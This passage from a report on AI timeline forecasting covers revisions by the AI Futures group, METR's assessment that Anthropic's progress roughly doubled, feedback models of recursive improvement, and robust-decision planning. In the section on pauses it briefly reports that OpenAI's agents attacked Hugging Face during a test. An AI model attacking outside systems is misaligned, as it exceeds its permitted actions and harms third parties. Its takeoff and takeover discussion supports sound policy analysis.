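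The present uplift matters more, and estimates of it differed widely. METR's February 2026 study of programmers found an uplift between 1.04x and 1.2x, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees reported an average of 4x. Raising the uplift from 1.2x to 4x, with the other two numbers unchanged, moves the date from May 2029 to September 2027.

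All three methods gave similar dates, which Lifland and colleagues found somewhat encouraging, but the ranges remained very wide. Lifland's 80% interval for an automated coder ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

The November update, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), focuses on a later milestone, the "superhuman AI researcher". At that point a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on AI than keep a team of the world's best researchers without AI. The table lists the two milestones separately because comparing an August date for one with a November date for the other would understate the change.

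| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Halstead's median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated coder | late 2029 | early 2032 | – |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | – |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | about the end of 2028 | about 2030 | – |
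| 10 November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 | 2027 |

The November forecasts also put the chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028 at 35% to 65%. All these forecasts assume that no one deliberately slows development.

### The surprise of November 2026

On 5 November METR published its assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. From this, Lifland and colleagues inferred that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI. In August, the probability of a speed-up of 1.7x or more by November had been below 4% even in Kokotajlo's model-based distribution, the most aggressive of the group's.

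Part of the gap comes from how the group had been measuring progress. It judged in April that events were moving about 65% as fast as in *AI 2027*, and in August about 70% to 90% as fast. In November it judged that AI's contribution to research was five months ahead of the scenario. These figures measure different things, so reality could be behind on one and ahead on the other. The horizon for real work looks much further behind. Naam calculates that the task lengths on the scenario's curve are more than a hundred times too long compared with the tasks that agents complete at Google and OpenAI, although Kokotajlo's group had warned that benchmark tasks and real ones might differ a lot.

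After the surprise, the group used several methods to date the superhuman AI researcher.

| Method | Forecast |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7x speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Straight-line extension of AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extension of how much coding speed-up each ECI point brings | July or December 2027 |
| Extension of the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
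| Exponential extension of employees' self-reported speed-up | mid-2028 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because nearly all of these methods rely on data from one company and several rely on its employees' own estimates. The February date deserves the least trust. It comes from a model that had just failed, and is based on what happened next in the few runs that matched the new figure. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2x in May 2026 moved the model's date later.

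A forecaster who gave the speed-up a 4% chance would need evidence 24 times as likely if the speed-up is real as if it isn't to reach 50%. METR's estimate is hardly that strong, since METR would not be surprised if the true overall acceleration were 1.3x. If AI caused 80% of that, AI alone would account for a speed-up of about 1.2x, within the range of 1.15x to 1.3x that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected for the year. Such a large revision makes sense mainly if the authors had also lost confidence in the August model. They say they examined several explanations for its failure but reached no strong conclusions.

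The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the revision to AI 2027 was in the right direction. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat less than 50% and warns that small changes in the rate of acceleration can change the date dramatically.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

Four METR researchers worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, which quotes METR's report at length, lists what Anthropic gave them: benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, internal surveys, and figures for headcount and spending on AI agents. They also interviewed about 15 staff. Anthropic withheld a small amount of information it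 considered too sensitive.

The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the AECI scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5x to 2.8x). Overall, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised by a true figure of 1.3x or 3x.

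The result depends on which models the researchers count. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* explains that Anthropic had finished training three unreleased models between July and October. Anthropic had estimated an acceleration of about 1.7x without the newest models. Progress looks steadier still in the public record, where the best score on Epoch AI's index rose about as fast between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra as it had since April 2024. Outside forecasters therefore can't see the most important data points until months later.

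Other choices affect the estimate even more. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how it analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4x when it includes other companies' models. METR offers two explanations for the 1.4x figure, according to *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth and mean that some of the acceleration isn't real. Or the acceleration may be real, and Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

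METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026, "perhaps" 80%, but thought other causes had mattered a good deal in late 2025. Interviewees said that AI was helping people do research rather than doing it alone. In informal polls, employees said that the newest model made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount.

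Infobae also gives METR's reasons why the 2x figure might mislead. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so real improvement may be smaller. Growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make almost any later rate look like an acceleration. On the other hand, progress could speed up further as AI takes over more research tasks. METR found no clear bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress in the next twelve months, but its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment, so it had little confidence in that finding.

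Few outsiders can check any of it because of Anthropic's redactions. METR says researchers at both organisations remained very unsure how to interpret much of the redacted evidence. According to Xataka's *Anthropic pidió frenar el desarrollo de la IA*, the missing material includes estimates of the acceleration in training, a breakdown of progress by compute, data and algorithms, forecasts for future models and the analysis of several bottlenecks. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR's team had some disagreements. METR took no payment, but it depends on Anthropic for access, and one co-author of the assessment received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the project.

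These are good reasons to treat 2x as a rough estimate, but they don't show that METR exaggerated. If anything, Anthropic had publicly claimed less, writing in an August document that AI was speeding up its research, though not yet by a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of that document gave a central estimate just below 2 and described a factor above 2 as plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

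To meet that threshold, progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI must be a plausible cause of the speedup. Cotra, who now works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has met both conditions. She adds in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

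OpenAI, by contrast, found only a small increase in its rate of progress on a metric similar to METR's, as Mother Jones notes. It also published richer data than Anthropic did. Perhaps Anthropic uses AI more effectively. Anthropic also started behind the frontier and had been catching up, which may have given it a one-time boost. A forecaster who applies 2x to the whole industry assumes that Anthropic is typical.

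### Spending, experiments and credit for the speed-up

Anthropic's progress sped up in a year when it was also buying more of nearly everything. According to Naam's summary of their work, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, though they leave open how much AI contributed. If they are right, the acceleration should fade when budgets stop growing, even if AI keeps improving.

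Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, names one such input. METR had ruled out faster growth in the compute for training models, but experiments need compute too. Tadepalli uses a formula from Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Labour here includes work done by AI. If research compute stays the same, making progress 1.7 times as fast takes about 2.6 times as much labour. If compute and labour grow together, 1.7 times as much of each is enough, and compute accounts for 45% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. A company whose researchers suddenly produce more ideas has good reason to buy more compute to test them. When Tadepalli includes this extra compute, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half.

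A forecast has to account for the supply of extra compute, even if the company bought that compute because AI had made its researchers more productive. A company can run as many copies of an AI researcher as its chips allow, but chip production takes years to expand. If nearly half the acceleration needs extra compute, a shortage of chips could slow it well before AI runs out of ideas.

### Can the feedback sustain itself?

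AI could speed up research without starting a runaway process, because ideas also get harder to find as a field advances. Economists who model this feedback ask which effect is stronger. In the model that Whitfill and colleagues used for compute slowdowns, better algorithms come from research effort *R*. Dividing both sides of their equation by the current level of algorithms, *A*, gives

growth rate of *A* ∝ *R*^*λ* / *A*^*β*

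where *λ* measures the gain from extra effort and *β* how quickly ideas get harder to find. While people do the research, *R* grows only as fast as companies can hire staff and buy chips. Now suppose that AI does all of it, and that algorithms which are twice as good let the same chips do twice as much research. Then *R* grows in proportion to *A*, and

growth rate of *A* ∝ *A*^(*λ* − *β*)

If *λ* is larger than *β*, each improvement makes the next one come sooner, even without more chips. If it is smaller, growth slows down even with AI doing all the research. Researchers haven't settled which is the case. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, in a 2025 analysis for the research group Forethought, gave a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for *λ*/*β*. If only the labour in Greenblatt's formula grows with *A*, while the compute for experiments stays fixed, the exponent becomes 0.55*λ* − *β*, and the ratio has to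 exceed about 1.8 for growth to speed up.

The next table shows how much depends on this. It measures progress in "old years", the amount AI improved per year before October 2025. The pace starts at METR's estimate of twice the old pace, and each old year of progress then multiplies it by a fixed factor.

| Change in pace with each old year of progress | Time to make ten old years of progress |
|---|---|
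| × 0.8 | 18.6 years |
| × 0.9 | 8.9 years |
| × 1 (pace stays at 2x) | 5.0 years |
| × 1.2 | 2.3 years |
| × 1.5 | 1.2 years |

If Anthropic's pace of progress doubled over roughly two years' worth of progress at the old pace, and AI caused all of the speedup, the factor was about 1.4. If most of the speedup came from catching up with rivals and a burst of spending, the factor could be close to 1 or below it. One year of data from one company isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, and the forecast ranges from about a year to nearly two decades.

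Data from before 2025 are of limited help because AI contributed so little to research then that its effect on the growth rate would have been too small to distinguish from noise, whatever the true factor was. Farmer and Lafond found that older data usually improve a technology forecast, but their result assumes that each technology behaves in much the same way throughout its history, and a process that changes its own growth rate does not. The absence of a runaway process so far is weak evidence that one is unlikely, since none could have started in those years. Forecasts of one in 2027 rely on only a few recent months of data.

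The argument from radical uncertainty is strongest against trend extrapolation when AI speeds up its own development. Everyone can describe both a runaway and a slowdown, but nobody yet has the data to say which one the present process will produce. New data could help quickly. If the factor is 1.2 or more, Anthropic's pace should be at least three times the old one by late 2027, and METR or a successor could measure that.

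### When a forecast changes what people do

The AI Futures group hopes for a deliberate slowdown, though its forecast assumes there won't be one. Lifland and colleagues use their November dates to argue for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If governments and companies followed this advice, the forecast would help prevent the event it describes, just as Lucas's workers changed their behaviour once they understood a new policy.

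Something like this had already begun in September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. He attributed recent progress mainly to AI's growing role in building new models. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while President Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed, according to The Indian Express. Company leaders who favored a slowdown gave projections of faster progress as one reason.

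Accidents did more than forecasts to bring about the companies' actual pauses in 2026, although an accident is more alarming to someone who expects much more capable models within a year. OpenAI stopped part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in August, and delayed its largest planned run until the 28th, after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. In late September it announced a broader pause for its most capable models after further incidents. Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training environments for several weeks.

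None of these pauses is clearly a trend break. If a company makes no progress for two weeks and then resumes its old rate, every later milestone comes two weeks later. At the recent rate, that is about a seventh of the time METR's horizon takes to double, which is too small a delay for METR to detect. Anthropic also finished training two models between August and October, and METR still found its pace to be double the old one.

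By contrast, a lasting agreement to halve the speed of every step would double the remaining time, whether or not AI speeds up its own development. The group's September 2027 date for a superhuman AI researcher was ten months away when the group published it, so at half speed the date becomes July 2028. Such an agreement would change the slope of the trend, and forecasters could not have used past compute or benchmark data to predict when companies would sign one.

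Publishing evidence can also speed up AI development. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions partly because revealing what drives the acceleration "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". A company that believes its rival will have a superhuman AI researcher next year has a reason to hurry, and investors have a reason to fund the faster work.

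Either response makes these forecasts harder to score. If companies slow down and no superhuman AI researcher appears in 2027, the group can fairly reply that its condition wasn't met, and critics can fairly reply that none would have appeared anyway. To keep the forecast testable, the group would need to state in advance how long a pause, or how large a cut in speed, counts as a deliberate slowdown, and how far each would move the forecast date.

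## Planning without a date: scenarios and robust decisions

Between December 2025 and August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an automated coder about two years earlier. Governments often take more than eight months to pass a law and staff the office that enforces it, so a plan built around one of his dates could be obsolete before it took effect. Planners who don't trust any single probability distribution over AI dates can instead look for actions that would work tolerably well whenever AGI arrives.

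### How robust decision making works

Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, set out a way to do this for long-term policy in general. They conceded that long-range prediction has a poor record, but worried that this record had put policymakers off thinking more than a few years ahead. Their method, robust decision making, replaces the question of what the future will bring with the question of which actions today would serve people's long-term interests. It has five steps:

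1. Planners choose the policies to compare, the facts they are unsure about, a measure of success, and a computer model that connects them.
2. The computer runs each policy through hundreds or thousands of futures, which planners select to cover the plausible range, whatever anyone thinks is most likely.
3. The planners search the results for the conditions under which each policy fails.
4. They revise the policies to fix the worst failures and run them again. They prefer a policy that does tolerably in most futures to one that is excellent in a few and disastrous in others.
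5. They pick signposts, which are measurements that would show a failure condition approaching, and decide how the policy should change if one appears.

Lempert's *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* (2019) describes the aim as to improve decisions rather than predictions. Planners can use probabilities, but only near the end, after they have found the conditions in which a policy fails. They can then ask how likely those conditions would have to be for another policy to become the better choice.

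A policy can also have a built-in way to adjust. *Shaping the Future* (Popper, Lempert and Bankes, 2005) gives the example of a "safety valve" in climate policy, which ensures that emissions fall but keeps the cuts from becoming too expensive.

Water agencies have used the method for years, because their older methods assumed that rivers would behave as they had in the past. *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, a separate chapter on water planning and climate policy, notes that rainfall and river flows now seem to be departing from the recent record. In 2013 David Groves and colleagues at RAND published an analysis of the Colorado River, carried out with the US Bureau of Reclamation. They tested the existing rules for managing the river against thousands of possible futures and looked for those in which Lake Mead, the river's largest reservoir, fell below 1,000 feet above sea level.

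The failures clustered where the river's long-term flow averaged less than 15 million acre-feet a year and its driest eight years averaged less than 13 million. (An acre-foot is enough water to cover one acre to a depth of one foot.) The first figure was close to the average of the past century, so the reservoir was at risk even without a large change in climate. The planners could then test packages of conservation and new supply against those conditions, and monitor the river's flow for signs that they were developing. They could do all this without agreeing on a probability for any climate forecast. In July 2022 the lake fell to about 1,040 feet.

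### A small example with invented numbers

A small table can show how the comparison works, although nobody has a tested model of AI policy comparable to the river model. Suppose a government has three options. It can launch a crash programme of emergency controls and heavy spending. It can build capacity by hiring technical staff, testing AI systems and drafting emergency powers for later use. Or it can wait. The invented scores below rate each outcome from 0 to 100. The numbers in brackets show regret, which is how far a policy falls short of the best available policy in that future.

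| Policy | AGI in 3 years | AGI in 10 years | AGI in 30 years | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash programme | 60 (0) | 60 (25) | 30 (60) | 60 |
| Build capacity | 30 (30) | 85 (0) | 70 (20) | 30 |
| Wait | 0 (60) | 50 (35) | 90 (0) | 60 |

Building capacity has the smallest maximum regret, so a planner who wants to limit the worst mistake can choose it without assigning probabilities to dates. A planner who has probabilities would instead choose the policy with the lowest average regret, which is also the one with the highest average score.

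| Chance of AGI in 3, 10 and 30 years | Crash programme | Build capacity | Wait | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 30%, 10% | 13.5 | 20 | 46.5 | Crash programme |
| 30%, 40%, 30% | 28 | 15 | 32 | Build capacity |
| 10%, 20%, 70% | 47 | 17 | 13 | Wait |

The crash programme is the best choice if the chance of AGI in three years is 60%, but each of the other policies is best under a different set of odds. If the remaining probability is split equally between the other two dates, the crash programme becomes the best choice once the three-year chance passes 52%, and waiting does once the 30-year chance passes about 62%.

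These thresholds can let officials agree on a decision without agreeing on the odds. If one official puts the three-year chance at 15% and another at 45%, and each splits the remaining probability equally, both would build capacity. On Savage's view, they are still acting as if the odds were in that middle range, but a range is much easier to defend than a single number.

### How planners have tried this for AI

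Sarma and colleagues recommend this kind of planning for AGI, although they sort policies by judgement instead of simulating them. Language models drafted most of their April 2026 review, and the researchers then checked it, removing some references to papers that did not exist. The review rates each type of evidence by how consistent and independent it is. Compute trends, investment and the general shift towards earlier forecasts rate high, scaling laws rate medium, and specific dates and forecasts of economic effects rate low.

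The review finds several gaps in the forecasting behind those dates. AGI has not arrived, so nobody can score forecasters on it. Small teams built the most influential compute models, and no one has systematically replicated their work or tested it for flaws. Evaluators are not always independent of the companies they evaluate. OpenAI funded the FrontierMath benchmark and had access to most of its problems and solutions, but the mathematicians who contributed problems learned this only on the day OpenAI announced a score. Sarma and colleagues propose adversarial reviews of the main models, forecasting tournaments on questions that resolve within six to 24 months, and monitoring much more often than once a year.

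A common argument for preparing early is that preparing too soon wastes some money, while preparing too late could be catastrophic. Sarma and colleagues give this argument some weight but also describe its drawbacks. Early rules can favour large companies that can afford to comply, obstruct defensive uses of AI, and discourage research, and nobody can count the research that never happens. The argument can also be used to justify almost any amount of spending. The review therefore prioritizes investments that help under any timeline, such as technical staff and the ability to test models, and matches other policies to different kinds of evidence.

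| Policy area | When to act | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Security and dangerous capabilities | When tests show the capability, before release | Harm can come before wide use |
| Research, training and infrastructure | Continuously | They take years to build and are costly to stop and restart |
| Jobs and retraining | When the effects appear in economic data | Effects are measurable, but support systems must already exist |

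This division makes much of the argument about dates unnecessary. A labour ministry doesn't need to know when AGI will exist if it can expand unemployment insurance as soon as displacement begins. But that works only if jobs disappear over years, and according to the review, they could disappear too quickly for retraining to help.

*The International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by international experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also avoids choosing a date. It treats three paths to 2030 as plausible: progress slows or levels off, continues at its recent rate, or accelerates sharply as AI speeds up AI research. A government can test a policy against all three, but it may have to repeat the test often. Sarma and colleagues note that the report's first edition, published in January 2025, needed two updates that year.

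*The future of AI*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), describes possible futures in much more detail. Its five scenarios are a plateau, dominance by a few large companies, international cooperation after an accident, an arms race, and a takeoff in which AI rapidly improves itself. Each has two endings, to show policymakers how later choices might matter. To build the scenarios, CFG listed 25 factors and reduced them to nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold. It then discarded combinations of answers that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped the rest, and asked 20 experts for comments. It chose not to give the scenarios probabilities.

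The philosopher Toby Ord spreads his probabilities over a wide range of dates. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, he gives a median of 2038 for AI that doubles the rate of scientific progress and could take over the world if its goals were wrong. His 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years away. He warns officials against assuming whichever credible date suits them, and against waiting for the uncertainty to clear, because by then only crude responses will be left.

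Ord thinks that governments should hedge more against early dates, but that people already working on AI risk may be betting too heavily on them. If transformative AI arrives in 2035, different companies may lead the field and different politicians will probably be in power. Work tailored to today's leaders could then be worth little, while a research field or organisation started now would have had time to grow.

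Ord also estimates how much expected value a slow project loses because transformative AI might arrive first. A book takes about five years to have an effect, and he gives transformative AI a one-in-five chance of arriving before then. Even if the book would be worthless in that case, it keeps 80% of its expected value, so if it was originally twice as valuable as a faster project, it remains the better choice. This conclusion depends on Ord's one-in-five estimate. If the chance were 60%, the book would keep only 40% of its value, and the faster project would be better. A planner who uses a broad distribution avoids false precision but still has to decide how much probability to assign to the next few years.

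### What a scenario can hide

Scenario methods have little measured track record, and nobody can show that a scenario without a probability was wrong. CFG acknowledges that there are still no standard frameworks for using these methods to govern technology. In the Colorado case, the method found a weakness in the river's management, but we can't observe how the same decades would have gone if planners had used an ordinary forecast. Nor can we infer from this one case how often the method leads to better decisions.

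Choosing the scenarios also reintroduces unstated probability judgements, because leaving a future out has the same effect as giving it a probability of zero. If the government in the invented example leaves out the 30-year future as too remote, the crash programme's greatest regret falls from 60 to 25. The greatest regret for building capacity stays at 30, so the recommendation switches to the crash programme although none of the scores has changed.

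The choice also depends on which policies are on the list. Suppose someone adds a halt to all large training runs, which scores 100, 20 and 0 for the three dates. Its greatest regret is 90, so nobody would choose it. But adding it raises the best possible score in the three-year future. The greatest regret of building capacity therefore rises to 70, and the crash programme, at 60, is again the choice.

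CFG's nine questions, for example, allow 512 combinations of answers. CFG left out the case in which powerful AI models are free to download but cause no large-scale misuse, "not because it is unlikely" but because futures with misuse seemed more relevant to policy. This removed a quarter of the combinations. The choice makes sense for planning a response to misuse, but a government using these scenarios to decide whether to restrict such models would compare the restriction only with futures in which the models do harm.

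The scenarios also assume that training compute initially grows by between 2.5x a year in the plateau scenario and 3.5x in the takeoff scenario, with growth slowing later. Even the fastest starts below the recent trend of about 5x a year. CFG gives good reasons for a slowdown, but a reader could easily assume that the range also covers a continuation of the trend. People who build scenarios should at least list what they left out and explain whether they thought it unlikely or merely less useful.

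The most serious practical objection is that a policy acceptable in every future may be too weak in the most dangerous one. In the invented table, building capacity scores only 30 if AGI arrives in three years, half the crash programme's score. Sarma and colleagues admit that under the shortest credible timelines, many of the preparations they recommend would not be ready in time. They conclude that governments should start at once and put the quickest measures first. That helps, but governments would still have to choose between taking strong measures now and waiting to learn more.

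The chance to learn is useful only if the government can act on what it learns. A capacity-building policy could include emergency powers that take six months to take effect. These powers would reduce the policy's regret in the three-year future if a reliable warning came a year ahead, but a month's warning would leave too little time for them to help much.

### What trend data still contribute

Even a planner who rejects forecasts for 2045 can use trends to rule out some near-term scenarios. The largest site developers have planned for January 2028 would have the computing power of 3.7 million H100 chips. If each chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second and the site runs at 40% of its top speed for nine months, it would complete about 3.5 × 10²⁸ operations. A training run of 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2027 is therefore very unlikely, because companies would already have to be building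 the data centres for it. Planners can't use the same calculation to rule out AGI by then, because nobody knows how much compute AGI needs.

Trends can also rule out a scenario on its original dates. In CFG's plateau scenario, finished in April 2025, investment has dried up and progress has flattened by late 2026. But the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index and AI companies' spending on compute were both still rising fast. An earlier sign came from RE-Bench, the test of machine-learning research. CFG started from a score of 0.75 for 2024 and assumed yearly gains of roughly 0.05 to 0.1 in its gradual scenarios. Its takeoff scenario had the score reaching about 1.21 by the end of 2025. Epoch AI reported a result of 1.13, although the comparison is rough because people run the test differently. A plateau that begins in 2028 is still possible, and policymakers should keep it among their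 scenarios.

Trend data can also serve as signposts, but these need careful definitions. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners should revise their assumptions about long timelines once AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, but they don't specify a success rate. We can take "several weeks" to mean at least 80 working hours. If the strongest models already had a 50% horizon of 40 hours in November 2026, as Todd estimates, they would pass 80 hours around March 2027 at METR's latest growth rate. If the standard is instead 80% success on the real research tasks that OpenAI's agents attempt, a rough extension of the trend from 16 minutes gives about 2039. A government and a company that both accept the trigger could therefore disagree for a decade about whether AI has reached it.

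Better definitions won't settle every case. CFG's threshold for automated AI research is a threefold speed-up. METR's assessment of Anthropic didn't rule out an overall acceleration that large, but outsiders couldn't check much of the evidence. A government that wants to use a signpost only a company can measure has to secure access to the evidence before it needs the result.

Sarma and colleagues also caution against "trip wires" that trigger a policy automatically, and prefer signposts that trigger a review. AI has already passed professional exams and saturated tests that researchers expected to last for years, and none of these events led to dramatic policy changes. A review avoids committing a government to a response that may no longer make sense, but officials can easily hold one and do nothing. A reasonable compromise is to decide in advance who must meet, how soon, and which measures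 they must either adopt or publicly reject.

Planners also need a growth rate to decide how early a signpost should come. Suppose a government wants a year's notice before models reach a 50% horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. The signpost should be at about 51 hours if the horizon doubles every seven months, but at about 17 hours if it doubles every 3.6 months. METR had already measured roughly 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview by May 2026.
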